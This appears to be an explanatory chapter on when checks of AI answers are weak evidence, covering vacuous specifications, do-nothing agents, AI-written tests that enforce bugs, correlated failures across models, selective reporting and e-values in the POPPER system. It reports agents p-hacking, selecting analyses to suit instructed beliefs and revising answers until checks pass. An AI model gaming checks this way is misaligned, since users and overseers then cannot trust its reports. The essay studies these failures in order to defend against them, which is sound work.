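Language models judged the Lean version of the theorem faithful to the original, and the proof compiled, even though the theorem's assumptions contradicted each other. Of the methods Mei and Douglas tried, only their detector caught the contradiction, and they had built it because a review of the proof had already exposed the problem. The case therefore shows that language models can miss contradictory assumptions, but it is weak evidence that the detector finds new ones.

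On three other sets of Lean statements, the vacuity detectors raised 39 flags, and expert reviewers judged 21 to be false alarms. Two of the sets had no finished proofs, so only step 1 applied, and many worthwhile theorems have trivial proofs. The complete method, which adds language-model judges and numerical spot checks, made fewer false passes but more false rejections. On one set of 351 labelled statements, it accepted 2.8% of the wrong ones and rejected 38% of the right ones, while GPT-5.5 alone accepted 9.4% of the wrong ones and rejected 11% of the right ones. The extra rejections are acceptable if people have time to review them.

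Language models are poor substitutes for the mechanical detectors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look for six types of error in 92 problems. Both models did badly at finding translation errors, which include contradictory assumptions. GPT-5.2 found 91% of all errors, but only 24% of its reports were correct.

### Trying an empty answer first

Informal checks can be vacuous for simpler reasons. A software test that runs a function without checking the result passes every program that does not crash. Such tests still raise coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing, so they can reach 100% coverage while checking almost nothing. A test that compares the result with the wrong value, because its author misread the task, at least rejects some programs.

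An AI agent can pass some benchmark tasks by doing nothing. In τ-bench, an agent plays a customer-service worker who can change records in a database, and the benchmark mainly checks whether the final database matches the expected one. If the company's rules forbid what the customer wants, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, report that a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the benchmark's airline tasks.

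Leaving the database alone is the right outcome in those tasks, but an agent that never started work passes the check just as one that read the rules and refused does. Suppose an agent scores 50%, including the 38% of tasks that the do-nothing agent passes. It has then completed only 12 of every 62 tasks that required it to do something, or 19%. The designers could report the do-nothing score beside every other score, or require the agent to tell the customer why it is refusing.

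Most checks have an equivalent of the do-nothing agent, and trying it first is an easy way to find out whether the check is vacuous. For a bug fix, the equivalent is the unchanged program. For the memory reading on Tomcat01, it is a period with no fault, and for tests of a specification, it is a specification that is always true.

People can test a check by running it on an empty answer, even when they cannot judge the AI's answer. If the empty answer passes, a pass is little evidence that an answer is true until the check is fixed.

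A check that rejects an empty answer may still be weak. The specification for the shortest list rejects an empty list when the collection contains [1, 2] and [3], because the result must have one element. It still accepts [9], which is not in the collection, and an engineer would discover that only by trying a wrong answer of the right length.

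## Tests that repeat the answer's own mistake

Even a precise check that is capable of failing can pass a wrong answer if its expected result came from the same misunderstanding as the answer. Suppose a shop asks an AI for a program that accepts returns "within 30 days" of delivery, meaning calendar days. The AI reads this as 30 working days, writes the program that way and writes a test for it. If an item arrives on Monday 1 June 2026, thirty working days end on 13 July (ignoring public holidays). The test requires the program to accept a return on 13 July and refuse one on 14 July, and the program passes.

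| Return date | What the shop wants | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | Accept | Accept |
| 2 July | Refuse | Accept |
| 13 July | Refuse | Accept |
| 14 July | Refuse | Refuse |

A program that counted 29 or 31 working days would fail this test, so it is a severe check for slips in counting and is neither vacuous nor loose. But its false-pass rate is 100% for the mistake the AI made. Unlike a vacuous criterion, it also fails every correct program, because a correct program refuses the return on 13 July.

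More tests by the same AI would not help, because the two readings differ only for returns from 2 to 13 July, and for those dates the AI will write the wrong expected result every time.

### Three reasons an author's own tests mislead

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) gives three reasons why passing tests can be poor evidence when one AI agent writes both a program and its tests.

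An agent that keeps revising its program until the tests pass can end up with a wrong one, because many programs that pass the tests are wrong.

The program and the tests can also be based on the same misreading, as in the returns example. This can happen without any pressure to pass, even if the program passes on the first attempt.

Finally, an AI that writes tests for its own program tests only the cases it thought of. Suppose it reads "30 days" correctly and writes a correct program, but never considers an order that arrives in two parcels. If someone later changes the program so that the 30 days run from the first parcel instead of the last, every test will still pass.

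These problems need different remedies. Hiding the tests from the agent stops it from tailoring its answer to them, but doesn't correct a test that wrongly counts working days.

### Tests written from faulty code

An AI that understands the request can still repeat a mistake in its tests. If it writes the tests by looking at the program, it may assume that whatever the program does is correct.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. Regression tests record how a program behaves now, so that developers notice if a later change breaks something. The researchers planted 60,780 small faults in code that developers had changed in SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three widely used Python libraries, across 145 sets of changes. They kept a fault only if the project's own tests missed it and a language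 model could write a test that exposed it within eight attempts.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then wrote a test for each remaining faulty version. It saw the code before the change and the faulty code after it, but never the correct version. It had up to six turns to write a test that passed on the faulty code and ran the changed lines. The researchers ran each finished test on both the faulty and the correct code.

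| Result | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches the fault: fails on the faulty code, passes on the correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Enforces the fault: passes on the faulty code, fails on the correct code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Too weak to reveal the fault: passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid: fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so a call with the default settings raised an error. The AI's test required that error, so it passed on the faulty code and would fail on the corrected code.

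Few tests caught a fault, partly because of the procedure. Tools of this kind keep a test only if it passes on the current code, but a test that catches a fault in that code must fail on it. The 2% to 5% that caught a fault remained only because Charoosaei and colleagues kept tests that still failed when the model ran out of turns. An ordinary tool would have discarded them. Among the tests that passed on the faulty code, 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas enforced the fault, and the rest were too weak to reveal it.

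Tests that enforce a fault tend to stay in place. The researchers carried each one forward through the project's later changes, and 83% to 91% still passed with the fault present at the end. When a developer eventually fixes the fault, the test fails, and they have to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong.

These figures come from planted faults, many of them small and some unrealistic, and from a single small model. Real bugs show the same effect. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) took 233 bugs from open-source Java projects and had eleven models write tests from either the buggy code or its later fix. Models shown the buggy code wrote more tests that enforced the bug and fewer that found it. For example, one method should treat the text "abc" as equal to the same text stored in a different kind of object. The buggy version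 returned "false", and a model that saw it wrote a test requiring "false".

Zhao and colleagues reduced the problem by having the model describe what the method was meant to do, then write tests from that description without seeing the code. Showing the description alongside the buggy code did not help much. A description drawn from buggy code can still help because a method's name and surroundings often reveal its purpose, and the researchers told the model that the code might be wrong.

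The faults in both studies did not come from the model that wrote the tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, came closer to the returns example by using mistakes that AI models had made. They asked five models to solve programming tasks from three benchmarks and kept wrong programs that failed no more than half of the benchmark's own tests. Tests that a model wrote after the faulty program caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests it wrote from the task description alone. Prompting the models to reason step by step made no apparent difference.

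Hiding the code helped, but the tests still missed three quarters of the faults. Some of those misses are probably shared misreadings, and others are tests that never tried the right input. The study's headline figures do not separate the two. The detection rates are also low because the researchers chose the hardest fault to detect for each task.

### A verifier in a fresh context

An alternative is to have another copy of the AI write the tests without seeing the first copy's conversation. Sion and April tested this in an experiment whose main hypotheses they registered in advance. They used three small services, for documents and payments, room booking, and equipment loans. They wrote the first, and two AI models that were not under test wrote the others. Each service came with a specification and a correct reference program. The three services had 46 planted faults in total, each a small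 edit that passed a basic set of tests but failed a more thorough hidden set.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. A verifier in a fresh context then wrote tests from the specification, without seeing the program, and added more after reading it. The verifier was either Claude Sonnet 5.5 again or GPT-5.5, from another provider. In two other versions, the Claude verifier did only one of these two stages.

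| Author of the tests | Planted faults caught | Tests that wrongly reject the correct program |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | 85.1% | 0.6% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification only | 90.6% | 1.9% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification and program together | 93.7% | 1.0% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification first, then program | 95.4% | 0.7% |
| Other provider, specification first, then program | 85.1% | 2.3% |

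The detection figures are averages over the three services. The complete process with the same model did better than the builder on 11 of the 46 faults, worse on one, and equally well on the other 34. On the equipment service, both caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run. The advantage therefore comes from about a dozen faults, although it also held on the two services that the researchers had not written, where the complete process did better on seven faults and worse on none.

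One of these faults involved the key that a customer's software attaches to each payment so that a retry does not charge the customer twice. The specification ties the key to the user, but the faulty version tied it to the login session, so a customer who logged in again and retried could pay twice. The builder's program handled this case correctly every time, but its tests never covered it. This fault and a similar one appeared 10 times in total. The builder's tests caught none of them, and the verifier caught 6.

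Individual tests rarely raised false alarms, but whole sets of tests did so more often. At first, between 7% and 11% of the verifiers' tests seemed to be wrong. Most of these failures came from a defect in the researchers' software, which ran some tests incorrectly, making them fail on every program. The defect was discovered because a builder rejected the resulting complaints about its program. Even with those tests run properly, the best verifier's tests would have blocked 8 of 15 correct programs from release if a single failed test were enough to block one. If each test has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, for example, about half of all sets of 100 tests will contain at least one wrong test. Most of the wrong tests required behaviour that the specification had left open.

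All 15 of the builder's programs passed the hidden tests, so Sion and April observed only the third of their problems, in which an author tests only what it thought of. This limits what the experiment can show about shared misreadings. A fresh context helped because the verifier thought of different cases. It is still unknown whether a fresh context would have helped if Claude had misread the specification.

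This is also the most likely reason that using a verifier from another provider added nothing. Such a verifier is most useful when it understands something that the builder misunderstood, and here the builder had not misunderstood anything. The results depended on how thoroughly the verifier looked for interactions to test, and GPT-5.5 seems to have looked less thoroughly than the Claude verifier. It used a little over half as many tokens, and it never raised two ambiguities in the specification that the Claude verifier raised in at least three runs out of five. But the study compared only one pair of models, so we can't tell whether the provider made the difference or GPT-5.5 was weaker at this task.

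### Whether separate programs fail independently

Software engineers faced the problem of shared mistakes long before AI. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority result. If the versions fail independently, two will rarely fail on the same input. Some engineers also proposed testing programs this way, counting an output as correct whenever two versions agree.

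For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two universities separately write a program that decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases before the researchers ran it on a million more. The versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent.

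About half of the faults involved more than one version. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. The students found the same parts of the problem hard. Knight and Leveson did not think that any of the shared faults came from an ambiguous specification, which they had already debugged in an earlier experiment.

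In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with an expected 115.

Most of the shared failures had the same cause. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, when they should have used the smallest circle that contains them. If the points are almost in a line, the circle through them can be huge even though a small one would contain them.

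Changing the coding tool gave little protection against this. Among pairs of faulty programs from different tools, 55% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of pairs from the same tool. If someone had checked one of the 21 faulty programs against a random one of the other 47 programs, the second program would have failed on exactly the same inputs about a quarter of the time. If it also gave the same wrong outputs, which is likely when two programs make the same mistake in a yes-or-no condition, the comparison would have shown no difference.

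Even so, voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Ron and colleagues treat this as strong evidence for the method, but one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for much of the gain. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting is good at removing mistakes that only one program makes, but it keeps any mistake that two of the three share.

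The launch program is a single, unusual task. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, mostly small or older ones, on 224 programming-contest problems. Among programs that had passed a few basic tests, 65.9% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. Voting among three programs gave 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. The figure was 27% for three programs from the same model and 44% for programs from different models. Changing the prompt made little difference. Even the best pair of models did not beat the strongest model alone.

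These results slightly overstate the problem for someone who only compares outputs. Two programs may fail on the same hard input for different reasons and give different wrong outputs, and comparing them would then show that at least one is wrong. But Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 partly correct programs by hand and found that even programs that failed on different inputs often had the same underlying fault. For one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, most of which came from the same bad shortcut.

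### Asking a second AI to write the check

Agreement from a second AI is evidence that an answer is right, but weaker evidence than it seems if both AIs tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose AIs misread requests like the shop's 20% of the time, always in the same way. The first AI's answer then has a 0.80 probability of being right. If a second AI misreads independently and agrees with the first, the probability rises to 0.94. If the second AI instead repeats 60% of the first AI's misreadings, agreement raises the probability only to 0.86. When the two disagree, each is equally likely to be right, and someone should ask the shop what it meant.

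The second AI should work from the original request, not from the first AI's program, notes or tests, because any of these can carry over the misreading. If the first AI wrote "30 working days" in its summary of the task, a second AI that reads the summary will very likely test for 30 working days, even if it comes from a different company. The evidence is stronger for withholding the program than for changing provider, but a different model is still a sensible choice if it is equally capable.

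If the original request is unclear, a second reader can misread it in the same way as the first. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) points out that a tester who does not know the intended behaviour both misses real bugs and rejects correct code. It recommends writing the requirements as a short list of rules and turning each rule into one test before using a larger model or more tests. For the shop, one rule would be that the last day for returns is the 30th calendar day after delivery. Writing that rule requires knowing what the shop wants, so the second AI may be most useful before any testing, by listing the questions that the request leaves open. In the study by Sion and April, verifiers that started from the specification raised at least one such question in 91% of runs.

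The shop's owner can also read the expected results without understanding the program. Anyone who wanted a 30-day limit will see that "Arrives 1 June, returned 13 July, accepted" is wrong. This works only if the test gives the dates. If it calculates the deadline with the same working-day formula as the program, the owner will see only that it passed.

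## Tests and answers selected because they pass

A strict check gives little protection against a false answer if the AI ran many checks and reported only one that passed. Suppose an AI runs 20 independent checks on a false answer, each with a false-pass rate of 5%. All 20 will reject the answer only 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20), so the answer will pass at least one check 64% of the time. A user who sees only the passing check will take the severity to be 0.95, but the severity of the whole procedure is 0.36.

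The table shows how a reported pass becomes weaker evidence that an answer is true as the AI tries more checks. In this hypothetical example, 30% of answers are true, and a true answer passes each check 95% of the time.

| Checks tried | Chance that a false answer passes at least one | Probability that the answer is true after one reported pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.89 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.65 |
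| 20 | 64% | 0.40 |
| 60 | 95% | 0.31 |

Checks on the same data tend to pass or fail together, so for 20 such checks the rate would be between 5% and 64%.

The extra checks do no harm if the AI reports them all. A true answer would pass about 19 of the 20 and a false answer would pass about one, so a user with the full list could easily tell them apart. If the AI must report a single pass, it can make each check stricter. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed false-pass rate by the number of checks. Dividing 5% by 20 gives a rate of 0.25% for each check, and a false answer then passes at least one check just under 5% of the time.

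An AI can also get a passing result by repeating one check until it passes. Suppose growers add plots to their soil trial in equal batches, test for a difference at the 5% level after each batch, and stop as soon as they find one. If the treatment does nothing, they will find a difference 8% of the time with at most two batches and 14% with at most five. With no limit on the number of batches, they are certain to find one eventually. Mayo cites this last result from the Bayesian statisticians Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage.

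Mayo's main example is a drug trial that shows no benefit. The researcher then searches the data by age, sex, employment and medical condition until he finds a group in which treated patients did better than controls. Mayo asks how often such a search would find some group like this even if the drug did nothing. If it usually would, the difference is no evidence for the drug, however large the difference is. She compares the researcher to the Texas marksman, who draws his target around a cluster of bullet holes.

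### How AI agents select analyses

Most data analyses involve several defensible choices, and each combination of choices is a separate check. In Fa and Culjak's vitamin D demonstration, the two agents with opposite instructions could choose how to weight the survey's respondents, whom to leave out, which other factors to adjust for and how to score depression. Three options for each choice would give 81 possible analyses. Each agent reported one that suited its instructions.

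*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports the same pattern on a larger scale. Agents whose instructions gave them opposing beliefs analysed the same data in political science, public health, psychology and biology. They often reached opposing conclusions, and many of their reports passed a methodological review. A reviewer who reads only the final report sees one reasonable analysis and cannot tell how many others the agent tried. The paper also describes a study of human researchers who analysed the same data on immigration and support for the welfare state. Those who opposed immigration tended to find that it reduces support, while those who favoured it tended to find the opposite.

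A cluster of results that barely pass a test is a sign of selection. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, and researchers often treat a value below 0.05 as a pass. The 0.05 threshold is a convention, so without selection, p-values should not cluster just below it. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) found such a cluster when coding agents reanalysed data from David Card and Alan Krueger's well-known minimum-wage study. Most of it came from agents that searched over alternative analyses, including different measures of employment. The amount of selection depended on the model and the context, so a user cannot assume that every agent selects results this way.

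Existing tools do little to prevent tests and answers from being selected because they pass. Ding and colleagues note that AI systems now routinely compute p-values but have no comparable tools for determining whether the test was appropriate, had enough power or needed a correction for the number of tests.

The traditional remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan of analysis before they collect the data, so they cannot test the plan on those data first. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) explains that this fails when the research instrument is a language model that anyone can already use, because a researcher can revise the analysis until it works and only then register it. The paper proposes registering the analysis for a model that has not come out yet. Public datasets have the same weakness. The health survey in the vitamin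 D demonstration dates from 2017–2018, so a plan registered today would not prove that nobody had already tried it on the data.

### Answers adjusted until the check passes

An AI can also keep the check and change the answer, so that the final answer is sure to pass. For example, a coding agent may revise its program until the tests pass, or an AI may see the data first and then propose an explanation that fits.

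Some philosophers of science concluded that data cannot support a hypothesis constructed from them. Ronald Giere argued that such data could not have refuted the hypothesis "even if it were wildly mistaken". Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, argues that Giere and others confuse two probabilities. One is the probability that the procedure ends with a pass, which is 100% for an answer fitted to the data. The other is the probability that it passes a *false* answer, which can be low.

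Opinion polls show that an estimate can be built to fit the data and still be reliable. If 45% of a random sample approve of a president, the pollster estimates that between 42% and 48% of the population do. The estimate always fits the sample because the pollster builds it around the sample, but with a large enough sample, a range built this way misses the true figure only about 5% of the time. A pollster who concluded that at least half the population approves, whatever the sample showed, would also always have an answer, but it would often be wrong.

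Mayo's other example is the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. Within a day, 19 callers had claimed responsibility, all after the first news reports. Anyone could have made such a claim, so the calls were poor evidence. Investigators found an identification number on a piece of the truck that had carried the bomb and traced it to the man who had rented the truck. Like the callers, they fitted their answer to facts they already knew, but their method would seldom have pointed to the wrong man.

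The same reasoning applies to an AI that proposes one cause after another until one passes a check. Suppose that 1% of the causes it proposes are right and that a right one passes 95% of the time. If the check has a false-pass rate of 5%, the cause that finally passes has only a 16% chance of being right. If the false-pass rate is 0.01%, the chance is 99%. The AI kept changing its answer until one passed in both cases, so the difference comes only from the false-pass rate. With the check from the bank, an engineer who searched the servers for a marked memory reading would nearly always end up blaming Tomcat01.

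Mayo thinks that the novelty of the data matters only because it affects severity. Data that nobody has seen usually give a false answer a chance to fail, but not always, since a loose prediction may hold even if the answer is false. Making the prediction first also carries a risk. Mayo quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who pointed out that a predicted value can influence an experimenter who knows it, much as known results can influence a theorist.

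Mayo's approach also explains why astronomers could use the 1919 eclipse photographs twice. They used the same star positions to estimate both how the plates' scale and alignment had changed between exposures and how far the sun had bent the light. Under a strict ban on using data twice, the photographs would not have counted as a test of Einstein's theory. But the astronomers used a standard method with known errors, and only on plates with enough stars to estimate all the unknown quantities, so they were unlikely to find a large deflection if there was none.

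### The dispute over the likelihood principle

Mayo's view that selection changes the evidence conflicts with the likelihood principle, under which the data provide the same evidence no matter how the tester chose the test or decided when to stop.

Suppose a tester compares an AI's program with an older one on new problems, and the AI's program does better on 9 and worse on 3. The tester may have planned to try 12 problems, or to continue until the AI's program lost for the third time. If the two programs are equally good, the chance of a result at least this favourable is 7.3% under the first plan and 3.3% under the second. If passing requires a chance below 5%, the same 12 results pass only under the second plan.

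People who accept the likelihood principle consider this absurd, because the tester's intentions do not change how good the programs are. Under both plans, the results are 4.8 times as probable if the AI's program wins 75% of the time as they are if it wins half the time.

Mayo replies that the plan determines how often the tester will be misled, and so affects how well the claim has been tested. She correctly says that the Bayesian mathematics showing that the stopping rule is irrelevant assumes a measure of evidence that already obeys the likelihood principle. But her own argument assumes that error probabilities are part of the evidence, which her opponents deny. Neither side can refute the other without assuming its own account of evidence.

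Bayesians can also say that a claim found by searching deserves a low prior probability. Mayo answers that the search affects the test's ability to find errors, not how believable the claim is. She adds that changing a prior because of the experiment someone intends to perform violates the Bayesians' own rules.

A better Bayesian reply is that the user should condition on how the report was produced. The user has learned that the AI *reported* a pass, which is different from learning that a particular check passed. If the AI tries 20 checks and reports any that passes, a reported pass is almost certain if the answer is true and has a 64% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, instead of 19 for a single check chosen in advance. With a prior of 0.3, the probability that the answer is true is 0.40, as in the table at the start of this section. This reasoning is consistent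 with the likelihood principle, because the selection changes the probability of the data the user has.

To use this reply, the user needs some idea of how the AI behaves. If the user thinks it equally likely that the AI ran one check or 20, a reported pass raises the probability that the answer is correct from 0.30 to 0.55. The user therefore has reason to ask the AI's operator for the log of everything the AI ran.

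The Bayesian account and Mayo's lead to the same caution for a user who sees only a selected report. They differ only when the user has the complete record, with all 12 comparisons in order. A Bayesian then ignores the tester's plan, while Mayo gives the claim that the AI's program is better a severity of 0.93 under one plan and 0.97 under the other.

### A test designer who wants the answer accepted

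Knowing exactly how a test works does not fully protect users if its designer wants them to accept the answer. In 2011 the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published a model of persuasion in which one party chooses a test and must report every result honestly, and the other knows the test's design. In their example, a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict a defendant chooses how to investigate the case.

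The same numbers apply to an AI system whose designer wants users to accept its answers. A user thinks an answer has a 30% chance of being true and will accept it if a test raises that chance to at least 50%. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers, of which 300 are true.

| Test | Answers accepted | False answers accepted | True answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Perfect: passes only true answers | 300 | 0 | 0 |
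| Passes all true answers and 3 in 7 false ones | 600 | 300 | 0 |
| Passes all true answers and half the false ones | 0 | 0 | 300 |

The designer's best test passes all 300 true answers and 300 of the 700 false ones, or 3 in 7. It can't pass more false answers than true ones, because the probability that a passing answer is true would then fall below 50%. If it passed half of the false answers, a pass would raise that probability only to 46%, and the user would reject everything.

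So the user accepts 60% of the answers, twice as many as with a perfect test. Half of the accepted answers are false, even though the user has reasoned correctly. A user who accepts an answer once it is 50% likely to be true considers accepting a false answer exactly as bad as rejecting a true one. Such a user makes 300 errors with the designer's test, the same as with no test, so only the designer benefits from it.

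In the model, the designer knows the user's prior and threshold and can set the false-pass rate precisely. Few real designers can do that, but they have the same incentive, because any test stricter than necessary means users accept fewer of their answers. A user can resist by deciding in advance how lax a test they will allow, and refusing to accept an answer just because it passed a laxer one.

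### E-values

The growers who test after every batch need a measure of evidence that lets them stop whenever they like, such as an e-value. An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true.

A test can be treated as a bet against the null hypothesis. The tester stakes one unit at odds that would be fair, or worse than fair, if the null hypothesis were true, so on average the tester would finish with no more than one unit. The chance of finishing with 20 units would be at most 1 in 20, so that result is evidence against the null hypothesis.

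*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) explains that the e-values from independent tests can be multiplied, which is like betting all the winnings from one test on the next. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the running product ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A tester who wants a false-pass rate of at most 5% can therefore continue for as long as they like and stop when the product reaches 20.

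Multiplying p-values does not give a valid p-value. Two p-values of 0.2 multiply to 0.04, but if the null hypothesis is true, two independent tests will give a product of 0.04 or less 17% of the time.

A likelihood ratio between two hypotheses fixed in advance is also an e-value. In the comparison of programs, if the two are equally good, the ratio favouring a 75% win rate will reach 20 at most 5% of the time, whatever the stopping plan. Mayo accepts this limit but says it applies only to two exact hypotheses chosen in advance. This is slightly too strict, because the limit also holds for a range of alternatives if the tester fixes their weights beforehand. But it fails if the tester chooses the alternative to fit the results. Mayo quotes the statistician George Barnard, who noted that there is always a rival hypothesis that "things just had to turn out the way they actually did".

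### How POPPER tests a hypothesis

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, used e-values in POPPER, a system in which language models design and run tests of a hypothesis. (This Huang is not the one who studied AI-written specifications.) One of their examples is that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, or IL-2, a signalling protein of the immune system. The null hypothesis is that it does not. POPPER works in rounds:

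1. A design agent proposes a sub-hypothesis, something measurable that should follow from the main hypothesis, such as a correlation between the activity of ZAP70 and that of genes in the IL-2 pathway. The null sub-hypothesis is that there is no correlation.
2. A relevance checker, another language model, scores the proposal from 0.1 to 1. If the score is too low, the design agent has to propose another test.
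3. An execution agent writes and runs code to carry out the test on existing data, and reports a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value *p* into an e-value, κ*p*^(κ−1), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1.
5. It multiplies this by the e-values from earlier rounds. If the product is at least 1/α, it declares the hypothesis validated. Otherwise it starts another round, up to a maximum of three or five, depending on the benchmark.

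With κ = 0.5, the e-value is 1/(2√*p*), so a p-value of 0.01 becomes 5 and a p-value of 0.05 becomes about 2.2. Huang and colleagues set α to 0.1, so the product of the e-values has to reach 10. A single test would need a p-value of 0.0025 or less to reach that, instead of the usual 0.1, because the method allows testing to stop at any time.

The product also includes the e-values of tests with weak results. Suppose a false answer gets a p-value of 0.04 on one of 20 tests and about 0.5 on each of the others. An AI that reported only the best result would claim a pass, but the product of all 20 e-values is about 0.003.

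POPPER's name is a little misleading, because Popper wanted scientists to try to refute their own hypothesis, while POPPER tries to refute the claim that the hypothesis is false. A failed prediction counts very little against the hypothesis, since with κ = 0.5 even the worst possible p-value only halves the product. If three predictions fail completely, one later p-value of 0.00003 is enough to validate the hypothesis. POPPER also treats a lack of evidence as a refutation, because the instructions for its final summary require it to report the hypothesis as false whenever the tests fail to reject the null hypothesis.

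### The ZAP70 example

The table shows the published ZAP70 example recalculated with κ = 0.5. The first round implies this value, since a p-value of 1 became an e-value of 0.5 in that round.

| Round | Test | P-value | E-value | Product | Published product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the IL-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Does ZAP70 activity correlate with IL-2 pathway genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
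| 3 | Do variants that change ZAP70 activity also change IL-2 pathway activity? | None | None | 2.67 | None |
| 4 | Do rare variants of ZAP70 go with differences in IL-2-related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 30.78 |

The three p-values give a combined e-value of about 61.5, twice the published figure. The system would get the published figure if it counted the third test, which did not produce a p-value, as an e-value of 0.5. The paper does not mention this, and its algorithm leaves failed tests out of the product. Both figures are above 10, so the hypothesis passes either way.

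Counting a failed test as 0.5 is the safer rule. If failed tests carried no penalty, an agent could abandon a test that was going badly for another, which would bring back the selection that e-values are supposed to prevent.

### The three assumptions

Huang and colleagues prove that POPPER validates a false hypothesis with a probability of at most α, provided that three assumptions hold.

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail |
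|---|---|---|
| Implication | If the main null hypothesis is true, every null sub-hypothesis is true | Two genes correlate although neither regulates the other |
| Sequential information | Each e-value averages at most 1 given the earlier data, and the agents' training and choice of test do not depend on the data about to be used | A model remembers published findings from the same dataset |
| Optional stopping | The decision to stop depends only on the data used so far | A person stops the system early for some outside reason |

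The third assumption is easy to meet because the stopping rule is automatic, but the second is harder. The design agent is supposed to see only the names and descriptions of the data tables, but its instructions also include example rows. The execution agent inspects the data before choosing a statistical test and sometimes refines the analysis after seeing a result. Selection can therefore occur within a round, where the e-values cannot correct for it. Huang and colleagues found no sign of such selection in the logs of 128 failed runs, but another language model did most of the classifying, and they checked only 30 of its classifications by hand.

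The relevance checker is meant to protect the first assumption, that the result could not be positive if the main hypothesis were false. But its scoring guide uses a looser standard, how strongly the result would support or undermine the main hypothesis. A correlation between two genes could score well on the guide and still violate the assumption. The design agent's instructions do include the stricter standard, but the agent applies it to its own proposal.

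### Error rates with and without the relevance check

To measure how often POPPER validates false hypotheses, Huang and colleagues randomly shuffled the values within columns of the data, which removed any links between the columns. To measure power, they used hypotheses from published research and, for two immune-system tasks, genes that a laboratory screen had identified as regulators. The second of these tasks concerned another signalling protein, interferon-gamma. The researchers ran each version five times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

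| Task | False hypotheses validated, with check | False hypotheses validated, without check | True hypotheses validated, with check | True hypotheses validated, without check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL-2 | 8.2% | 34.0% | 58.0% | 89.7% |
| Interferon-gamma | 8.5% | 30.0% | 59.1% | 71.7% |
| Published hypotheses in six fields | 10.3% | 13.4% | 63.8% | 61.0% |

Without the relevance check, the false-pass rate on the IL-2 task was more than three times the nominal 10%. The e-value arithmetic was the same in both versions, so the difference came from the tests used. Given a prior of 0.3, a validated IL-2 hypothesis has a 0.75 probability of being true with the check and 0.53 without it. The check is worth using for that gain, even though it makes POPPER miss many more true hypotheses.

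The choice of model mattered even more. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, the complete system validated 78% of the false IL-2 hypotheses. With OpenAI's o1, it validated 3.1% of the false hypotheses but only 33.6% of the true ones. Newer models will probably do better than any of these, but the mathematical guarantee does not hold for a model that breaks the assumptions behind it.

Three of the researchers also rated 90 proposed tests with the relevance checker's scoring guide. They rated 77% of the tests strongly relevant, compared with 84% or 85% for the checker (the paper gives both figures), so the checker is somewhat lenient. Outside experts might have found a larger gap, since the raters were not independent of the project. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.55.

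In a separate comparison, nine computational biologists did about as well as POPPER on the IL-2 task but took almost ten times as long. They attempted only 18 hypotheses in total, so the comparison could have detected only a large difference in accuracy.

The researchers warn that limiting false passes does not guarantee that most validated hypotheses are true. If every hypothesis POPPER receives is false, every one it validates will be false.

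### From association to regulation

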